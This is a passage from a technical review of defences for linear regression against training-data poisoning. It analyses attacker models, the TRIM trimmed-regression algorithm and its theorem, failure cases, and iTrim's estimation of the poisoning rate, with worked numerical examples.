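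Computing time can be a further obstacle. In *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination*, Diakonikolas and colleagues study the case where clean samples contain no noise. The features are independent standard normal variables, and the error in each recorded value is independent of them and exactly zero with probability at least 1 − ε. In principle, on the order of d/(1 − ε) samples are enough to recover the coefficients exactly, but the known fast algorithms need about d/(1 − ε)². With d = 100 features and 1% of the samples clean, that means 10,000 samples in principle and a million for the fast algorithms, ignoring constants.

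Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that much of this gap is inevitable. Their result covers statistical-query algorithms, which use only averages over the data, each accurate to within some tolerance, and never individual samples. Many common methods work this way or can be adapted to do so. They prove that any such algorithm needs either an impractical number of queries or averages as precise as those from about √d/(1 − ε)² samples, which is 100,000 samples in the example. They conjecture that the true requirement grows with d rather than √d, which would match the existing algorithms.

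### What changes when the attacker sees the features

If the corruption can depend on the features, a defender can no longer tolerate corruption in a majority of the samples. When fewer than half are corrupted, the error a defender can guarantee depends on how much freedom the attacker has. In their 2026 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues compare several models of the attacker for Gaussian linear regression. The table gives the best error that any method can guarantee under each model, up to a constant factor.

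| What the attacker can do | Best possible error | Does it vanish as N grows? |
|---|---|---|
| Add errors unrelated to the features | σ√(d/N) / (1 − ε) | Yes, even if ε is above one half |
| Choose the values according to the features, but corrupt every kind of sample at the same rate ε | σ(√(d/N) + ε/√log(Nε²/d + e)) | Yes for small ε, but very slowly |
| Also choose which kinds of sample to corrupt, at an average rate of ε | σ(√(d/N) + ε) | No |
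| Choose the features as well (Huber contamination) | σ(√(d/N) + ε) | No |

Here e is the constant, about 2.718, that keeps the logarithm from falling below 1. The result in the second row was a surprise because an earlier paper had claimed that the error in this model could not fall below the order of σε. Diakonikolas and colleagues found a mistake in that paper's proof. The result is also an exception to a statement by d'Orsi and colleagues that, against attackers who adapt to the data, the error cannot go to zero unless the corrupted share does too.

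The improvement comes from samples with extreme features. An error of δ in the slope changes the prediction at x by δx. If the attacker can corrupt a share ε of the samples at each x, they can hide a change of about σε in the recorded values, and therefore a slope error of about σε/x. This is σε at x = 1 and a third of that at x = 3. The defender can therefore discard the samples with small x and fit a line to the rest by median regression, which minimises the sum of absolute residuals instead of squared ones.

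With a million samples, one feature and an ε of 10%, median regression on the whole dataset has an error of about 0.10σ. Using only the roughly 2,700 samples with an x above 3 or below −3 reduces the error to about 0.04σ, again ignoring constants. These extreme points are the most valuable samples because their features are guaranteed to be genuine under this model, whereas robust methods usually discard such points because an attacker may have planted them. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the error shrinks even faster if extreme features are more common than in a normal distribution.

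More data helps very little beyond this point. According to the formula in the table, increasing the dataset from a million to a trillion samples reduces the term with ε only from about 0.033σ to 0.021σ.

The attacker can also cancel the advantage by concentrating the corruption on samples with large |x|. Hiding a slope error of δ everywhere requires corrupting a share of the samples at x that is proportional to δ|x|/σ. The average of |x| under a standard normal distribution is about 0.8, so the average share is proportional to δ/σ, and a budget of ε can hide an error of order σε. This is the rate in the third row, and the attacker achieves it without changing any features. The second row therefore applies only to an attacker who can write anything in a corrupted record but cannot choose which records to corrupt. Someone who has taken over a random selection of sensors might fit that description.

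Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi make a similar distinction for systems that evolve over time. Their "oblivious" attacker chooses which time steps to corrupt without seeing the data, but can then enter any values, including ones that depend on the clean data. Their error bound has a term proportional to the square root of the corrupted share, and this term does not shrink as the record gets longer. They say the bound is probably not the best possible for the coefficients alone.

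A strong attacker can cause at least as large an error as the attacker in the table's third row, but not a much larger one if the features are Gaussian with a known covariance. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, the fast algorithms whose error is close to σε under Huber contamination also work against a strong attacker.

### What the assumption of clean features buys

The method that achieves the rate in the second row searches every direction in feature space, which is infeasible with many features. Discarding samples whose features are small overall does not work as a shortcut, because with many independent features nearly all samples are about equally far from the centre and there are hardly any extreme ones to select.

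Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that a statistical-query algorithm can reduce the error from the order of σε to σδ only by using exponentially many queries or a precision that would take a number of samples equal to d raised to a power proportional to (ε/δ)². Reducing δ by a factor of five therefore multiplies the exponent by 25. They prove a similar limit for tests based on low-degree polynomials, another common stand-in for fast algorithms. These results are strong evidence that no fast algorithm can do much better than σε, though they do not rule one out.

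Ordinary median regression is easy to compute and already achieves σε when the features are clean. A defender with limited computing time therefore gets about the same rate whether or not the attacker can alter the features. Assuming clean features lets the defender use a simpler method, but that method fails badly if the assumption is false.

Suppose that 99 clean samples have a true slope of 0 and no noise, and that their features average 0.8 in absolute value. An attacker adds one sample with x = 1,000 and y = 50,000. For a line through the origin with slope b between 0 and 50, the absolute residuals add up to 79.2b on the clean samples and 1,000(50 − b) on the poisoned one. Median regression minimises the total, which is smallest at b = 50, so it fits the poisoned sample exactly. The attacker can produce any slope by changing y. Diakonikolas and colleagues use the same kind of point to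 show that the error of median regression is unbounded under Huber contamination.

Experiments with Huber regression fit this pattern. Huber regression also has an error close to σε when only the recorded values are corrupted. In tests by Müller and colleagues, it was one of the two models that withstood Flip, an attack that keeps the features realistic. Jagielski and colleagues tested it on house prices against their optimisation attack, which can also move the features, and its MSE was 3.28 times that of undefended ridge regression. The poisoning rates differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Even so, a defender who had seen only the Flip results would have had a poor idea of how Huber regression performs against the optimisation attack.

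### Does hiding the dataset help?

Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, examine how much keeping the training data secret weakens an attacker. They compare an attacker who inspects the sample before corrupting it with one who must decide beforehand how to corrupt each possible data point. The second attacker is oblivious only in a broad sense, because they can still plan to lower the value of every sample with a large x.

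Blanc and Valiant prove that any task a defender can solve against the attacker who commits beforehand can also be solved, with enough additional data, against the one who sees the sample. The defender collects a much larger dataset and runs the original algorithm on a random subset of it. An attacker who has seen the full dataset can tailor the corruption to it, but does not know which samples the defender will draw, and so loses most of the advantage. They conclude that private data is not much more robust than public data.

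The number of samples needed can be very large. If the original algorithm needs n samples, their theorem requires a dataset whose size grows as n⁴, so an algorithm that needs 1,000 samples would require on the order of a trillion, before other factors. That is an upper limit, but some increase is necessary. In their example of estimating how many different values a uniform distribution can take, the requirement rises from about n to about n² when the attacker can delete samples after seeing them. For a dataset of fixed size, keeping the samples secret from the attacker may therefore still matter.

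The equivalence also depends on the problem. The required dataset grows slowly with the number of possible values of a data point, which is finite on a computer but infinite in theory. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) shows that when the task is to learn a whole distribution, an attacker who adds points after seeing the sample can be strictly more powerful than one who chooses them beforehand. When the task is to decide which of two known distributions produced the data, *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) finds that the defender needs a similar number of samples against either attacker, once the contamination rate is rescaled by a constant factor.

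This does not make the attacker in the first row of the table more dangerous. That attacker is weak because its errors cannot depend on the features, and Blanc and Valiant's theorem does not cover that restriction. Keeping the dataset secret does not impose the restriction, since Flip works without the dataset.

### Why researchers test with full access

White-box tests are useful even though an outsider would rarely know the exact training data and the trained coefficients, because a defender cannot check what an attacker knows. A defence that works only while the data are secret may fail after a leak or against an insider. The transfer results also suggest that keeping the data secret gives little protection in practice, since attackers with substitute data did nearly as much damage in most cases.

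A white-box test gives only a lower limit on the damage the worst attack can do, and in the transfer results an attack with less information sometimes does more damage. It therefore makes sense to run attacks such as Flip as well, especially on nonlinear models. Müller and colleagues note that the optimisation attack is impractical for deep neural networks because the computation for each step grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

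"Full access" may also not include access to the defence. The optimisation attack of Jagielski and colleagues predicts how an undefended model will respond to each poisoned sample. When they used it to evaluate TRIM and other defences, the attacker knew the training data and the model but did not adapt the samples to the defence.

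## Trimmed regression: the TRIM algorithm and its theorem

Jagielski and colleagues designed TRIM to withstand the attacks in their own paper, and Müller and colleagues still called it the state of the art two years later. Its theorem assumes nothing about how the attacker chooses the poisoned samples or how the clean data are distributed, but the defender has to supply the number of clean samples.

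TRIM builds on least trimmed squares, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1984 and which minimises the sum of only the h smallest squared residuals. *Non-asymptotic analysis of the performance of the penalized least trimmed squares* (2025) gives its breakdown point as 50%, compared with 0% for least squares and median regression. Statisticians often set h by convention, and *Least trimmed squares regression with missing values and cellwise outliers* (2026) gives 75% of the dataset as a typical choice, which protects the fit if at most 25% of the samples are outliers. For TRIM, Jagielski and colleagues instead set h to the exact number of clean samples. They also applied the method to models that penalise large coefficients, such as ridge regression and LASSO.

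### How TRIM works

The dataset contains N samples, of which n are clean and p = αn are poisoned. TRIM does the following:

1. Choose n of the N samples at random.
2. Fit the model to them.
3. Calculate the residual of every sample in the dataset, and keep the n samples with the smallest absolute residuals.
4. Refit the model to those n samples and record its loss, which is the MSE plus any penalty on the coefficients.
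5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the loss is the same as in the previous round, then return the model.

The loss never rises from one round to the next, because step 3 picks the n samples that the current model fits best and step 4 finds the best model for those samples. There are finitely many ways to choose n samples out of N, so the algorithm must eventually stop. Jagielski and colleagues prove this, but their only upper limit on the number of rounds is the number of possible subsets, about 10²⁶ for 100 clean and 25 poisoned samples. In their experiments, TRIM needed a few dozen rounds at most.

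The TORRENT algorithm by Bhatia and colleagues alternates between the same two steps as TRIM. TRIM's theorem, unlike TORRENT's, also covers attackers who choose the features and does not require the clean features to be well spread out.

### The theorem and its proof

Let L be the loss of the model trained on the clean samples alone. Of all the ways to choose n samples and fit a model to them, take the one with the lowest loss. The theorem states that, if α is below 1, there are at least (1 − α)n clean samples on which this model's MSE is at most

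L/(1 − α).

The proof takes three steps:

1. The n clean samples are one possible choice and have a loss of L. The best choice therefore has a loss of at most L, and its squared residuals add up to at most nL.
2. At most αn of the samples in the best choice are poisoned, so at least (1 − α)n are clean.
3. The squared residuals of these clean samples also add up to at most nL, so their average is at most nL/((1 − α)n) = L/(1 − α).

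For example, suppose the clean model has an MSE of 0.01 on 100 clean samples, and the attacker adds 25 poisoned samples. The squared residuals of the best 100 samples add up to at most 1. At least 75 of these samples are clean, so the MSE on the clean ones is at most 1/75, or about 0.0133.

The proof does not depend on the position of the poisoned samples, so the theorem holds for any attack that adds samples and leaves the n clean samples in the dataset. If an attacker alters existing samples, the theorem applies only with n as the number of clean samples left unaltered and L as the loss of a model trained on those.

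Jagielski and colleagues write the factor as 1 + α/(1 − α), which equals 1/(1 − α), and note that it is at most 1.25 when α is at most 20%. In terms of the poisoning rate ε, the factor is (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

| Poisoning rate ε | Poison-to-clean ratio α | Factor in the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.2% | 1.04 |
| 16.7% | 20% | 1.25 |
| 20% | 25% | 1.33 |
| 33.3% | 50% | 2 |
| 45% | 81.8% | 5.5 |

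Their experiments used poisoning rates of 4%, 8%, 12%, 16% and 20%. They define the poisoning rate as the attacker's share of the whole training set, although a misprint in the formula gives the clean share instead. By that definition, the factor is at most 1.25 for every rate except 20%, where it is 1.33. The factor grows without limit as ε approaches one half.

For ridge regression and LASSO, the bound is looser because L includes the penalty. If the clean model has an MSE of 0.01 and the penalty adds 0.005, the bound at α = 25% is 0.015/0.75 = 0.02, twice the clean MSE. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge this but know of no attack that exploits it.

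### The clean samples that the bound leaves out

The theorem bounds the error on (1 − α)n clean samples but not on the other αn, which may be the ones the model fits worst. Jagielski and colleagues argue that this omission matters little, because the MSE on a large part of the clean data should be close to the MSE on all of it. That would be reasonable if the part were chosen at random, but the (1 − α)n samples are in the best subset because the model fits them well.

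Suppose there are 100 clean samples, with 80 at (0,0), ten at (1, 0.8) and ten at (1, 1). The clean model predicts 0 at x = 0 and 0.9 at x = 1, and its MSE is 0.002. The attacker adds 20 samples at (1,0), so α is 20%. The best-fitting 100 samples are now the 80 at (0,0) and the 20 poisoned ones, because the line y = 0 fits them all perfectly.

The theorem holds in this example. It allows an MSE of up to 0.0025 on 80 clean samples, and the flat line's MSE on those at (0,0) is zero. But the MSE on all 100 clean samples has risen by a factor of 82, from 0.002 to 0.164. The attacker did not need extreme values, since every number lies between 0 and 1, the range Jagielski and colleagues allow their attacker. A better search algorithm would not help, because the flat line is the true optimum.

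The same weakness appears in the earlier example of patients who take a second drug, where an attacker can add one false record for each real one. Such features are common in practice. Jagielski and colleagues turned each category in their data, such as the neighbourhood of a house, into a separate feature that is 1 for members and 0 otherwise. This increased the number of features from 81 to 275 for the house prices and from 67 to 167 for the warfarin data. A few poisoned samples can outweigh the real members of a small category.

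A bound on the error over all the clean data therefore needs an assumption about how those data are spread out, like those Bhatia and colleagues make for TORRENT. Jagielski and colleagues call their result stronger than earlier work because it relies on fewer assumptions, but it guarantees less.

### Stopping at the wrong line

The theorem describes the global optimum, but TRIM may stop at a local optimum that neither of its two steps can improve. Jagielski and colleagues note that no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding the global optimum.

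In the five-point example, the clean samples are (0,0), (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3), and the poisoned one is (4,0). Suppose the defender correctly sets n to 4, and TRIM happens to start from (0,0), (1,1), (2,2) and (4,0). The line fitted to these points has slope −0.03 and intercept 0.8.

| Sample | Prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| (1,1) | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| (2,2) | 0.74 | 1.26 |
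| (3,3) | 0.71 | 2.29 |
| (4,0), poisoned | 0.69 | −0.69 |

The clean sample (3,3) has the largest residual, so TRIM leaves it out and keeps the same four samples as before. The loss does not change, so the algorithm stops. The MSE on the clean samples is 1.87, almost double the 0.96 for ordinary least squares on all five samples, even though the defender specified the number of corrupted samples correctly.

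There are only five possible starting subsets in this example, one for each sample that TRIM can leave out at first.

| Left out at the start | Left out at the end | Final slope | MSE on clean samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) | −0.2 | 1.84 |
| (1,1) | (3,3) or (4,0), which tie | −0.03 or 1 | 1.87 or 0 |
| (2,2) | (3,3) | −0.03 | 1.87 |
| (3,3) | (3,3) | −0.03 | 1.87 |
| (4,0), poisoned | (4,0) | 1 | 0 |

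TRIM always finds the correct line from only one of the five starts, and never finds it from three. Because L is zero here, the theorem's limit is zero error on at least three clean samples. The correct line meets this limit, but the line with a slope of −0.03 passes through none of the four clean samples.

With more data, a lucky start becomes very unlikely. Suppose a dataset contains 467 clean samples and 117 poisoned ones, so ε is 20%. A random subset of 467 samples will contain about 94 poisoned ones, so TRIM's first model will be close to the undefended model. TRIM's success then depends on whether the poisoned samples have larger residuals than the clean ones under a model that they have already distorted.

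### Better searches

Statisticians have long known about this problem. *A Fast Algorithm for S-Regression Estimates* describes a common remedy, FAST-LTS, which runs the same alternating steps from many starting points. The version in the robust statistics package robpy draws 500 starting subsets by default, whereas TRIM uses one.

Restarting helps most if the starting subsets are small. In the five-point example, two samples are enough to fit a line, and six of the ten possible pairs are clean and give the correct line immediately. But a model with six features and an intercept needs seven samples, and at an ε of 20% the chance that all seven are clean is 0.8⁷, or 21%. For 274 features it is 0.8²⁷⁵, or about 2 × 10⁻²⁷, so millions of restarts would almost certainly not find a clean subset.

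Restarts also help only if the model with the lowest loss is a good one. In the example with 80 samples at (0,0), the attacker's flat line has the lowest loss, so a more thorough search is more likely to return it.

Another option is to search for the true optimum, but this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. In *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares*, Meng, Gómez and Mazumder (2026) warn that alternating methods can end far from the optimum, and that a suboptimal model may lack the statistical advantages of least trimmed squares. Earlier exact solvers could handle roughly 100 samples and ten features. On synthetic data with 5,000 samples and 20 features, their new solver took one minute to find a solution provably within 1% of the optimum. In the worst case, the number of branches it must examine grows as N to the power of the number of features plus one,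 a bound too large to be useful for data with hundreds of features.

Meng and colleagues also state the problem in a way that does not require n. Their solver adds a fixed penalty μ for every sample it leaves out, and it leaves out those with an absolute residual above √(2μ). With μ = 0.02, for example, the cut-off is 0.2. The defender does not need to know how many samples are poisoned, but must judge how large a clean sample's residual can be.

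A local optimum can still be a good result. *A General Family of Trimmed Estimators for Robust High-dimensional Data Analysis* (2016) proves error bounds that apply to any local minimum of least trimmed squares. It models corruption as an arbitrary error in the recorded value, and the bounds require conditions on the data. *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* uses randomness to escape the points where such algorithms get stuck, but its guarantee covers only oblivious corruption. Both results depend on restrictions that Jagielski and colleagues wanted to avoid.

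### The original experiments

Since their theorem does not cover the model that TRIM returns, Jagielski and colleagues relied on experiments to show that the algorithm works. They took 1,400 records from each of the warfarin, loan and house-price datasets, split them equally into training, validation and test sets, and averaged the results over five runs. For each dataset and model, they used the version of their optimisation attack that did the most damage.

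They compared TRIM with four older defences, but left the method of Chen and colleagues out of their graphs because its results varied so much. The other three work as follows:

- **Huber regression** has a setting for how large a residual must be before its penalty becomes less steep. Jagielski and colleagues tried five values.
- **RANSAC** fits a model to a small random sample and counts how many of the other samples lie far from it. If there are too many, it tries again with a new random sample. Jagielski and colleagues accepted a model only if it had fewer outliers than there were poisoned samples, so this defence also made use of the true number.
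- **RONI**, short for "reject on negative impact", trains the model with and without each sample and removes the samples that make predictions worse on a validation set. The validation set had 50 samples and could itself contain poisoned ones.

On house prices, the attack raised the MSE of undefended ridge regression to 60 times that of the clean model. RANSAC reduced this to 4.66 times. Compared with the undefended model, Huber regression had more than three times the MSE, and RONI's was 18% higher. Jagielski and colleagues explain that RONI came from spam filtering, where a single email containing every word in the dictionary can do visible harm. In regression, each poisoned sample has only a small effect, so removing one at a time reveals little.

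They report that for both ridge regression and LASSO, TRIM's MSE was within 1% of the clean model's on all three datasets, except in one case where it was 6.42% lower. TRIM was also the fastest defence, taking 0.02 seconds on average on the house price dataset, compared with 0.33 seconds for RANSAC, 7.86 for Huber regression and 15.69 for RONI.

These results are much better than the theorem guarantees, but TRIM was given the true number of poisoned samples. Müller and colleagues object that this amounts to using an oracle, and they show that TRIM's error rises when the number is wrong.

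Jagielski and colleagues' explanation for the other defences' failure is also puzzling. They say that Huber regression and RANSAC failed because the poisoned samples resembled clean ones and were not obvious outliers. But TRIM also relies on large residuals to identify poisoned samples, and its first model should be almost as distorted as the undefended one, so samples that were hard for the other methods to spot should have been hard for TRIM too.

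### The order of the rows

Weerasinghe and colleagues got worse results for TRIM than the published ones, and found a likely reason. The code that Jagielski and colleagues released appends the poisoned samples to the clean ones to build the training set. TRIM then starts from the first n rows, which are exactly the clean data, instead of from n random rows as the published algorithm specifies.

TRIM therefore started from the clean model it was supposed to find. It only had to detect that the poisoned samples were far from the correct line, which is much easier than finding the line. The five-point example also lists its poisoned sample last, so the released code would start from the only subset from which TRIM is certain to succeed.

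Starting TRIM from the clean rows can also hide a flaw in the method. In the example with 80 samples at (0,0), the clean model has residuals of at most 0.1 on the clean samples and 0.9 on the poisoned ones. TRIM would therefore keep all the clean samples and return the clean model, even though the attacker's flat line has a lower loss. Real datasets do not list their clean rows first, so the published results are weak evidence of how TRIM would perform for a defender.

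Weerasinghe and colleagues shuffled the rows before running TRIM. They tested it on ridge regression with five datasets, at poisoning rates of up to 20%. The datasets cover loans, house prices, suspicious radio transmissions in a simulated network, the stability of a simulated electricity grid, and computer hardware performance. They used Jagielski and colleagues' optimisation attack with two ways of choosing the initial response values, which lie between 0 and 1. Inverse flipping replaces y with 1 − y, and boundary flipping also rounds the result to 0 or 1. The table shows how much each defence changed the average MSE relative to an undefended model, with boundary flipping first and inverse flipping second.

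| Dataset | Features | TRIM | RANSAC | Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 274 | −38% / −70% | +53% / +62% | +100% / +47% |
| Radio transmissions | 111 | +32% / +7% | +20% / +62% | +29% / +7% |
| Loans | 88 | −2% / −1% | +33% / +23% | +22% / +24% |
| Electricity grid | 12 | −7% / −1% | −6% / −1% | −7% / −2% |
| Computer hardware | 6 | −86% / −62% | −70% / −83% | −36% / −40% |

TRIM still helped on four of the five datasets, but on the radio transmissions its error was higher than with no defence, by 31.76% under boundary flipping and 6.83% under inverse flipping. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also found that, against attacks designed to be hard to detect, some defences do worse than none.

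Even where TRIM helped, it could leave much of the damage in place. On house prices with boundary flipping, TRIM cut the error by 38%, while a version of Weerasinghe and colleagues' N-LID defence cut it by 87%. TRIM's error was therefore nearly five times N-LID's, and is unlikely to have been within 1% of the clean model's error, as it was in the original experiments.

RANSAC and Huber regression reduced the error on the two datasets with few features but increased it on the other three. Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest that noise in many dimensions keeps poisoned samples from standing out. RANSAC has another problem, because a random subset large enough to fit many features will almost certainly include poisoned samples. Jagielski and colleagues tried subsets of 25 samples or more, and at an ε of 20% even a subset of 25 is free of poisoned samples only 0.4% of the time.

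Row order may not explain the whole difference between the two sets of results. Weerasinghe and colleagues also used larger training sets for the loan and house-price datasets, with 840 samples instead of about 467, and chose their own attack settings. They do not report results for TRIM on the same data without shuffling, which would have isolated the effect of row order.

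## What happens when the assumed number is wrong, and attempts to estimate it

TRIM's theorem assumes that the defender keeps exactly as many samples as there are clean ones. The proof extends to a defender who keeps a different number, m, but the result depends heavily on whether m is too small or too large.

### Keeping too few samples, or too many

As before, the dataset has n clean and p poisoned samples, and L is the MSE of the clean model on the clean data, with no penalty on the coefficients. Suppose first that m is greater than p but no greater than n:

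1. The m clean samples that the clean model fits best have an average squared residual of at most L, so their squared residuals add up to at most mL.
2. The best choice of m samples, with a model fitted to them, does at least as well, so its total is also at most mL.
3. At most p of the chosen samples are poisoned. At least m − p are therefore clean, and the MSE on these is at most mL/(m − p).

When m = n, this is the theorem of Jagielski and colleagues. When m is greater than n, step 1 fails because there are not enough clean samples. Any choice of m samples includes at least m − n poisoned ones, and the attacker decides how large their residuals are. The table shows three cases with n = 100 and p = 20.

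| Samples kept (m) | Assumed poisoning rate | Poisoned samples that must remain | Bound on the MSE | Clean samples covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 0 | 1.5L | 40 |
| 100 | 16.7% (correct) | 0 | 1.25L | 80 |
| 110 | 8.3% | 10 | None | None |

Limiting the range of the data restores only a weak guarantee in the last case. If all values and predictions lie between 0 and 1, each of the ten extra samples adds at most 1 to the total. With L = 0.01, the total is at most 11, so the MSE on the 90 or more remaining clean samples is at most 0.12, twelve times L.

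The factor of 1.5 for m = 60 can understate the harm from overestimating, because the bound now leaves out 60 of the 100 clean samples. Overestimating can do harm even when nobody has attacked. The earlier dataset has 80 samples at (0,0), ten at (1, 0.8) and ten at (1, 1). If it contains no poisoned samples but the defender assumes a poisoning rate of 20%, TRIM's first model will almost certainly fit the samples at (0,0) nearly perfectly and miss the other 20 by about 0.1, so TRIM discards those 20. Every line through (0,0) then fits the remaining data, and even a tiny ridge penalty selects the flat one. The MSE on all 100 samples rises from 0.002 to 0.164, which is as much damage as 20 well-placed poisoned samples did.

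### Experiments with wrong guesses

Müller and colleagues measured the effect of assuming the wrong poisoning rate on the warfarin, loan and house-price data. They added 4% of poisoned samples with their Flip attack, ran TRIM with assumed rates of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10%, and trained regression models on the samples it kept. (Their percentages are poison-to-clean ratios, which differ negligibly from ε at this level.) The error on separate test data was lowest when the assumed rate was 4% and rose on both sides. Poisoned samples stayed in the training set when the assumed rate was below 4%, while at higher rates TRIM removed clean samples and the remaining data no longer represented the test set.

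They conclude that defenders need something better than "blind overestimation". They say the quality of a usable defence should not depend too much on a correct guess of the poisoning rate, and the defence should not make the model worse when the data are clean.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on TORRENT, which also keeps the samples with the smallest residuals. They predicted Airbnb rental prices after corrupting between 5% and 40% of the prices in the training data. They gave TORRENT either the true corruption rate or a random value within 25% or 50% of it. For a true rate of 40%, those ranges are 30% to 50% and 20% to 60%. The table gives the mean absolute error.

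| Method | New York, 5% corrupted | New York, 40% | Los Angeles, 5% | Los Angeles, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 18.1 | 50.2 | 33.5 | 190.7 |
| TORRENT, true rate | 8.0 | 8.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| TORRENT, within 25% | 8.2 | 11.0 | 16.2 | 36.5 |
| TORRENT, within 50% | 8.6 | 18.9 | 16.9 | 69.4 |

A poor guess of the poisoning rate hardly mattered when the true rate was 5%, but it more than quadrupled the error in Los Angeles when the rate was 40%. One reason is that the same relative mistake miscounts many more samples at a higher rate. Because some guesses were too high and others too low, the averages do not show whether overestimating or underestimating did more harm.

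Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set TRIM, Sever and a third defence, Proda, to reject 40% of the samples while the true rate ranged from 0 to 45%. At a true rate of 10%, such a defence must discard at least a third of the clean samples. The three defences nevertheless tended to do well at low rates and badly at high ones, so even a large overestimate does not always do serious damage. The damage depends on how much the discarded samples would have contributed. If thousands of samples follow the same line, losing a third of them changes little, but a rare category may disappear entirely. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also found that some defences were worse than none against hard-to-detect attacks, though some of that harm may have come from the excessive rejection.

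### Why cross-validation cannot choose the rate

Machine learning analysts usually choose a setting by cross-validation. They train a model on part of the data with each candidate value, measure its error on the rest, and pick the value with the lowest error. Müller and colleagues point out that this requires clean validation data, while a defender with a single dataset must assume that every part of it contains poisoned samples.

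Poisoned validation data can bias the comparison towards a model distorted by the attack, as well as add noise. Suppose four of 100 held-out samples are poisoned. A good model has a mean squared error of 0.01 on the clean samples and 0.81 on the poisoned ones, for an overall average of 0.042. A distorted model has errors of 0.02 and 0.49, for an overall average of 0.039. Cross-validation selects the distorted model, although its error on clean data is twice as high.

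With least squares and a large dataset, the linear model with the lowest average squared error on held-out poisoned data is the one fitted to all the poisoned training data. Choosing the assumed rate by cross-validation will therefore tend to give zero, which means using no defence.

Comparing median errors instead would limit the influence of the poisoned samples. But the median also ignores errors on any minority of clean samples. In the dataset with 80 samples at (0,0), the median error is zero for every line through that point, whatever the line predicts for the other 20. If the defender has a small set of trusted data, that would solve the problem.

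Training error alone doesn't help estimate the corruption rate. Dropping the samples with the largest residuals almost always lowers the average error, so choosing the rate with the lowest error would nearly always mean choosing the highest rate tried.

### iTrim: looking for the kink

Müller and colleagues look at how fast the training error falls as the assumed poisoning rate rises. A poisoned sample with a large residual adds far more to the MSE than a clean one, so the error should drop steeply while TRIM is removing poisoned samples and level off once they are gone. On the warfarin data with 4% poisoned samples, the training error of kernel ridge regression, a nonlinear model, fell by several orders of magnitude between assumed rates of 0 and 4%, then hardly changed at higher rates. The test error was lowest at an assumed rate of 4%.

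Their defence, iTrim, searches for this kink:

1. Choose a maximum rate, a number of candidates r and a threshold t.
2. Spread the r candidate rates evenly from zero to the maximum.
3. Run TRIM with each candidate rate, train the model on the samples it keeps, and record the training error.
4. Starting from the lowest rate, find the first candidate whose training error differs from that of the candidate before it by less than t.
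5. Run TRIM at that rate and return the samples it keeps.

Suppose there are 100 clean samples with an average squared residual of 0.003 and four poisoned ones with squared residuals of 0.8 each. If the fitted model barely moves, the search looks like this:

| Assumed ratio | Samples kept | Poisoned samples left | Training MSE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 104 | 4 | 0.034 | |
| 2% | 102 | 2 | 0.019 | 0.015 |
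| 4% | 100 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.016 |
| 6% | 98 | 0 | 0.0027 | 0.0003 |

The first change below the recommended threshold of 0.001 occurs between 4% and 6%. iTrim's published rule returns the later of the two rates, so it chooses 6% even though the kink is at 4%. The rule also cannot return zero, because the first candidate rate has no earlier one to be compared with. As written, iTrim therefore always discards some real samples from a clean dataset. This mildly violates its designers' second requirement, though a finer grid would reduce the violation.

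### How well iTrim worked

Müller and colleagues tested iTrim on 26 datasets with seven regression models, using the Flip attack at poisoning rates between 0 and 10%. They shuffled the poisoned samples into the training data, so TRIM could not benefit from the order of the rows. To imitate a defender who prefers to guess too high, they set TRIM's assumed rate and iTrim's maximum rate to 14%.

iTrim had the lower test error almost throughout. Its advantage was clearest when the true rate was below 8%, and the two defences became more alike as the true rate approached 14%. One run took 1.6 minutes on average. The comparison shows that searching for a rate is better than always assuming 14%. It does not show how close iTrim came to TRIM with the true rate.

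They also report detailed results for warfarin doses with 2% of poisoned samples. The table gives the mean absolute error of the predicted dose.

| Model | Clean data | Poisoned | Poisoned, with iTrim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 8.52 | 11.07 | 8.51 |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 |
| Kernel ridge | 8.41 | 10.98 | 8.41 |
| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 8.49 |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 |
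| Ridge regression | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 11.19 |
| Median | 8.49 | 11.07 | 8.51 |

iTrim brought the median error back almost to its level on clean data. It also reversed the fall in acceptable doses, which Müller and colleagues define as those within 20% of the correct one. With iTrim, the median change from clean data was zero. The worst remaining case was support vector regression, with 2.9% fewer acceptable doses than on clean data.

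These are good results, but the attack was easy to resist. Huber regression without any defence had an error of 8.46, slightly below the median with iTrim, and it can be used without knowing the poisoning rate. Flip also gives its samples the most extreme recorded values, and this kind of poisoning produces a clear kink.

### What iTrim still has to be told

iTrim replaces the poisoning rate with a threshold and a maximum rate. Müller and colleagues argue that neither needs careful tuning. They scale all features and recorded values to lie between 0 and 1, and report that thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.05 performed about equally well on their 26 datasets.

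The upper end of that range is hard to reconcile with the published rule. With six candidates and a maximum of 14%, each step removes less than 3% of the samples, which can lower the MSE by at most about 0.03 if no squared residual exceeds 1. A threshold of 0.05 would therefore stop the search at the first step, regardless of the data.

A threshold of 0.001 has the opposite problem on noisy data. Suppose a dataset is clean, but its residuals follow a normal distribution with an MSE of 0.05. Discarding the worst 2% of samples lowers the MSE by about 0.006, and each further 2%, up to 10%, lowers it by at least 0.002. No candidate passes the test, so the search keeps removing clean data. The threshold works when the clean MSE is about 0.003, which was the average for most models in the 26-dataset experiment. A defender therefore has to know roughly how noisy the clean data are to set the threshold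 properly. The solver by Meng and colleagues needs a penalty for each discarded sample instead of a number of samples, and choosing that penalty requires a similar judgement.

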